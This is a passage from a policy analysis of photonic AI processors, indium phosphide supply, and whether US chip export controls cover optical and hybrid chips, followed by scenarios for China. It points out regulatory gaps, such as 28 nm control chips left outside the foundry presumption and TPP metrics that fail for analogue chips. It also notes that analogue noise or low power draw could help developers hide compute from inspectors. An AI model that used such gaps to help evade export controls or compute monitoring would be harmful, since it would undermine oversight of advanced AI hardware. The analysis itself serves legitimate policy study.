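China approved more exports later that month, but *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) reports that suppliers found the relief limited. By August China had eased some of its controls, but buyers were signing long-term contracts to secure scarce wafers, according to *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026). *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) describes supply as still very tight in late November.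 The shortage continued after China eased its controls, so demand is probably now a larger cause than the licences. The newest optical modules typically have eight lanes instead of four, so each one needs almost twice as much indium phosphide.

Indium phosphide scores well on two of the four tests for a chokepoint, concentration and lack of substitutes. But new supply can be built faster than in most of the other cases, since a new wafer plant takes two to three years. Nvidia has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, and Coherent plans to more than quadruple its indium phosphide capacity in Texas by the end of 2027. China's leverage should therefore be greatest in the next few years, before photonic processors are likely to matter much.

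China and the United States each have legal authority over part of the supply, but blocking exports would also hurt companies at home. If China stopped exporting the wafers, the Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink would run short of the American and Japanese lasers they put in their modules. American data centres would run short of modules if the United States blocked exports of the lasers.

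### Do American chip rules cover light?

The American rules of October 2022 explicitly covered analogue chips. Analogue numbers have no bit length, so the rules multiplied an analogue chip's speed by 8 instead of by bit length. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the four-part definition containing that provision with simpler paragraphs (Federal Register, 2023). In August 2026, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* applied the performance thresholds to circuits with "one or more digital processing units".

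The House Select Committee on China concluded in 2024 that photonic and hybrid chips were "likely not covered". That is probably right for a chip like ACCEL, which does nearly all its work in analogue form. It is less clear for hybrids such as Lightmatter's, which contain digital processors. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) adds up "all processing units" on a circuit, and the list of examples includes in-memory processors, many of which are analogue. The Commerce Department could reasonably argue that one digital unit brings the whole circuit under the rule. (The control list has also long had an entry for "optical computers". But the regulations define these as machines whose logic is made of directly coupled optical devices, which probably excludes processors that convert their results to electronic form after each layer.)

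Even if the rule applies, its measurements don't suit these chips:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Multiplied by | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| Meteor-1 | 2,560 | 8 | 20,480 |
| ACCEL, counting its glass plates | About 4,570 | 8 | About 36,600 |

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Lightmatter's processor, which can run many different networks, falls far below it. ACCEL, which sorts pictures into a few categories, scores slightly higher than Nvidia's B200 if officials count the way ACCEL's designers do. Performance density works even less well as a measure, because it divides TPP by the area of chips with non-planar transistors, the type used from about 16 nm downwards. A photonic processor with 28 nm electronics has no such area, so the formula divides by zero.

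Restoring the 2022 wording would be easy, but it would do little about chips that China makes for itself and would matter more for chips that Chinese companies order abroad. Foreign foundries must presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. That presumption doesn't cover the 28 nm control chips Lightelligence has used, so a Chinese photonic company can probably still buy those from TSMC, unless another rule applies to the buyer.

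### Harder to count, harder to check

Photonic processors would also weaken schemes for monitoring AI chips, because inspectors would have many older factories to watch as well as a few advanced fabs. If the processors were ten times as efficient as H100s, a data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s would need about as much power and cooling as one with 1,000 H100s, and inspectors would probably miss it in satellite images.

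Checking past work would also be harder. Analogue noise makes every run slightly different, so inspectors who reran a developer's logged work would have to accept some mismatch. A dishonest developer could try to hide other work within that margin. Inspectors could still count high-bandwidth memory and perhaps lasers, since both would come from few suppliers.

### Two other routes around EUV

Linking many weaker chips is much further along. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has named networked computing as one way to make up for weaker individual chips, and CloudMatrix already runs existing models this way, though it uses a lot of electricity and memory. CloudMatrix depends on optical links, so photonics is most useful to China today for connecting electronic chips.

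Huawei's other route is to stack layers of circuitry. Problems with heat and yield could delay its first stacked accelerator beyond 2030, but stacking would let Huawei keep its digital designs and most of its software. A photonic processor would need new designs and new software, so stacking seems less risky for the next five years.

### Three scenarios

Through 2030, light will most likely carry much more data while electronics keep doing the arithmetic. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers would remain important, and laser suppliers would become important too. The main indicator to watch is the share of new accelerators that exchange data with their immediate neighbours through light instead of copper. That share is small today outside Huawei's systems, but if Nvidia and Amazon adopt such links in their next designs, as Patel and colleagues expect, it will rise quickly.

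Photonic processors might instead take over one job, most plausibly reading prompts. An independent test would show this if a complete server, including its lasers, converters and memory, used less energy per token than Nvidia's current system to read prompts for a 70-billion-weight model. ARIA's trial of Lumai's hardware could provide the first such figures. China would gain less than it might expect. Photonic replacements for Huawei's prompt-reading chip, the 950PR, would free some of SMIC's advanced capacity, but Huawei would need more high-bandwidth memory to use that capacity for chips that generate text quickly.

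In the scenario that Chen and Yao described, Chinese photonic processors replace advanced accelerators and EUV stops mattering much for AI. An early sign would be Chinese photonic output equal to 10 percent of Huawei's, measured by how fast the chips run real models. At Huawei's 2026 level, that would be the equivalent of 88,000 H100s a year. Making that many processors like Lightmatter's would take almost 30 production lines the size of CHIPX's, even with no defects. China would also need far more fast lasers than its companies make now. Better designs could reduce the number of lines and lasers needed, but factories on nearly that scale would take years to build, and other governments would probably notice them before the chips arrived.
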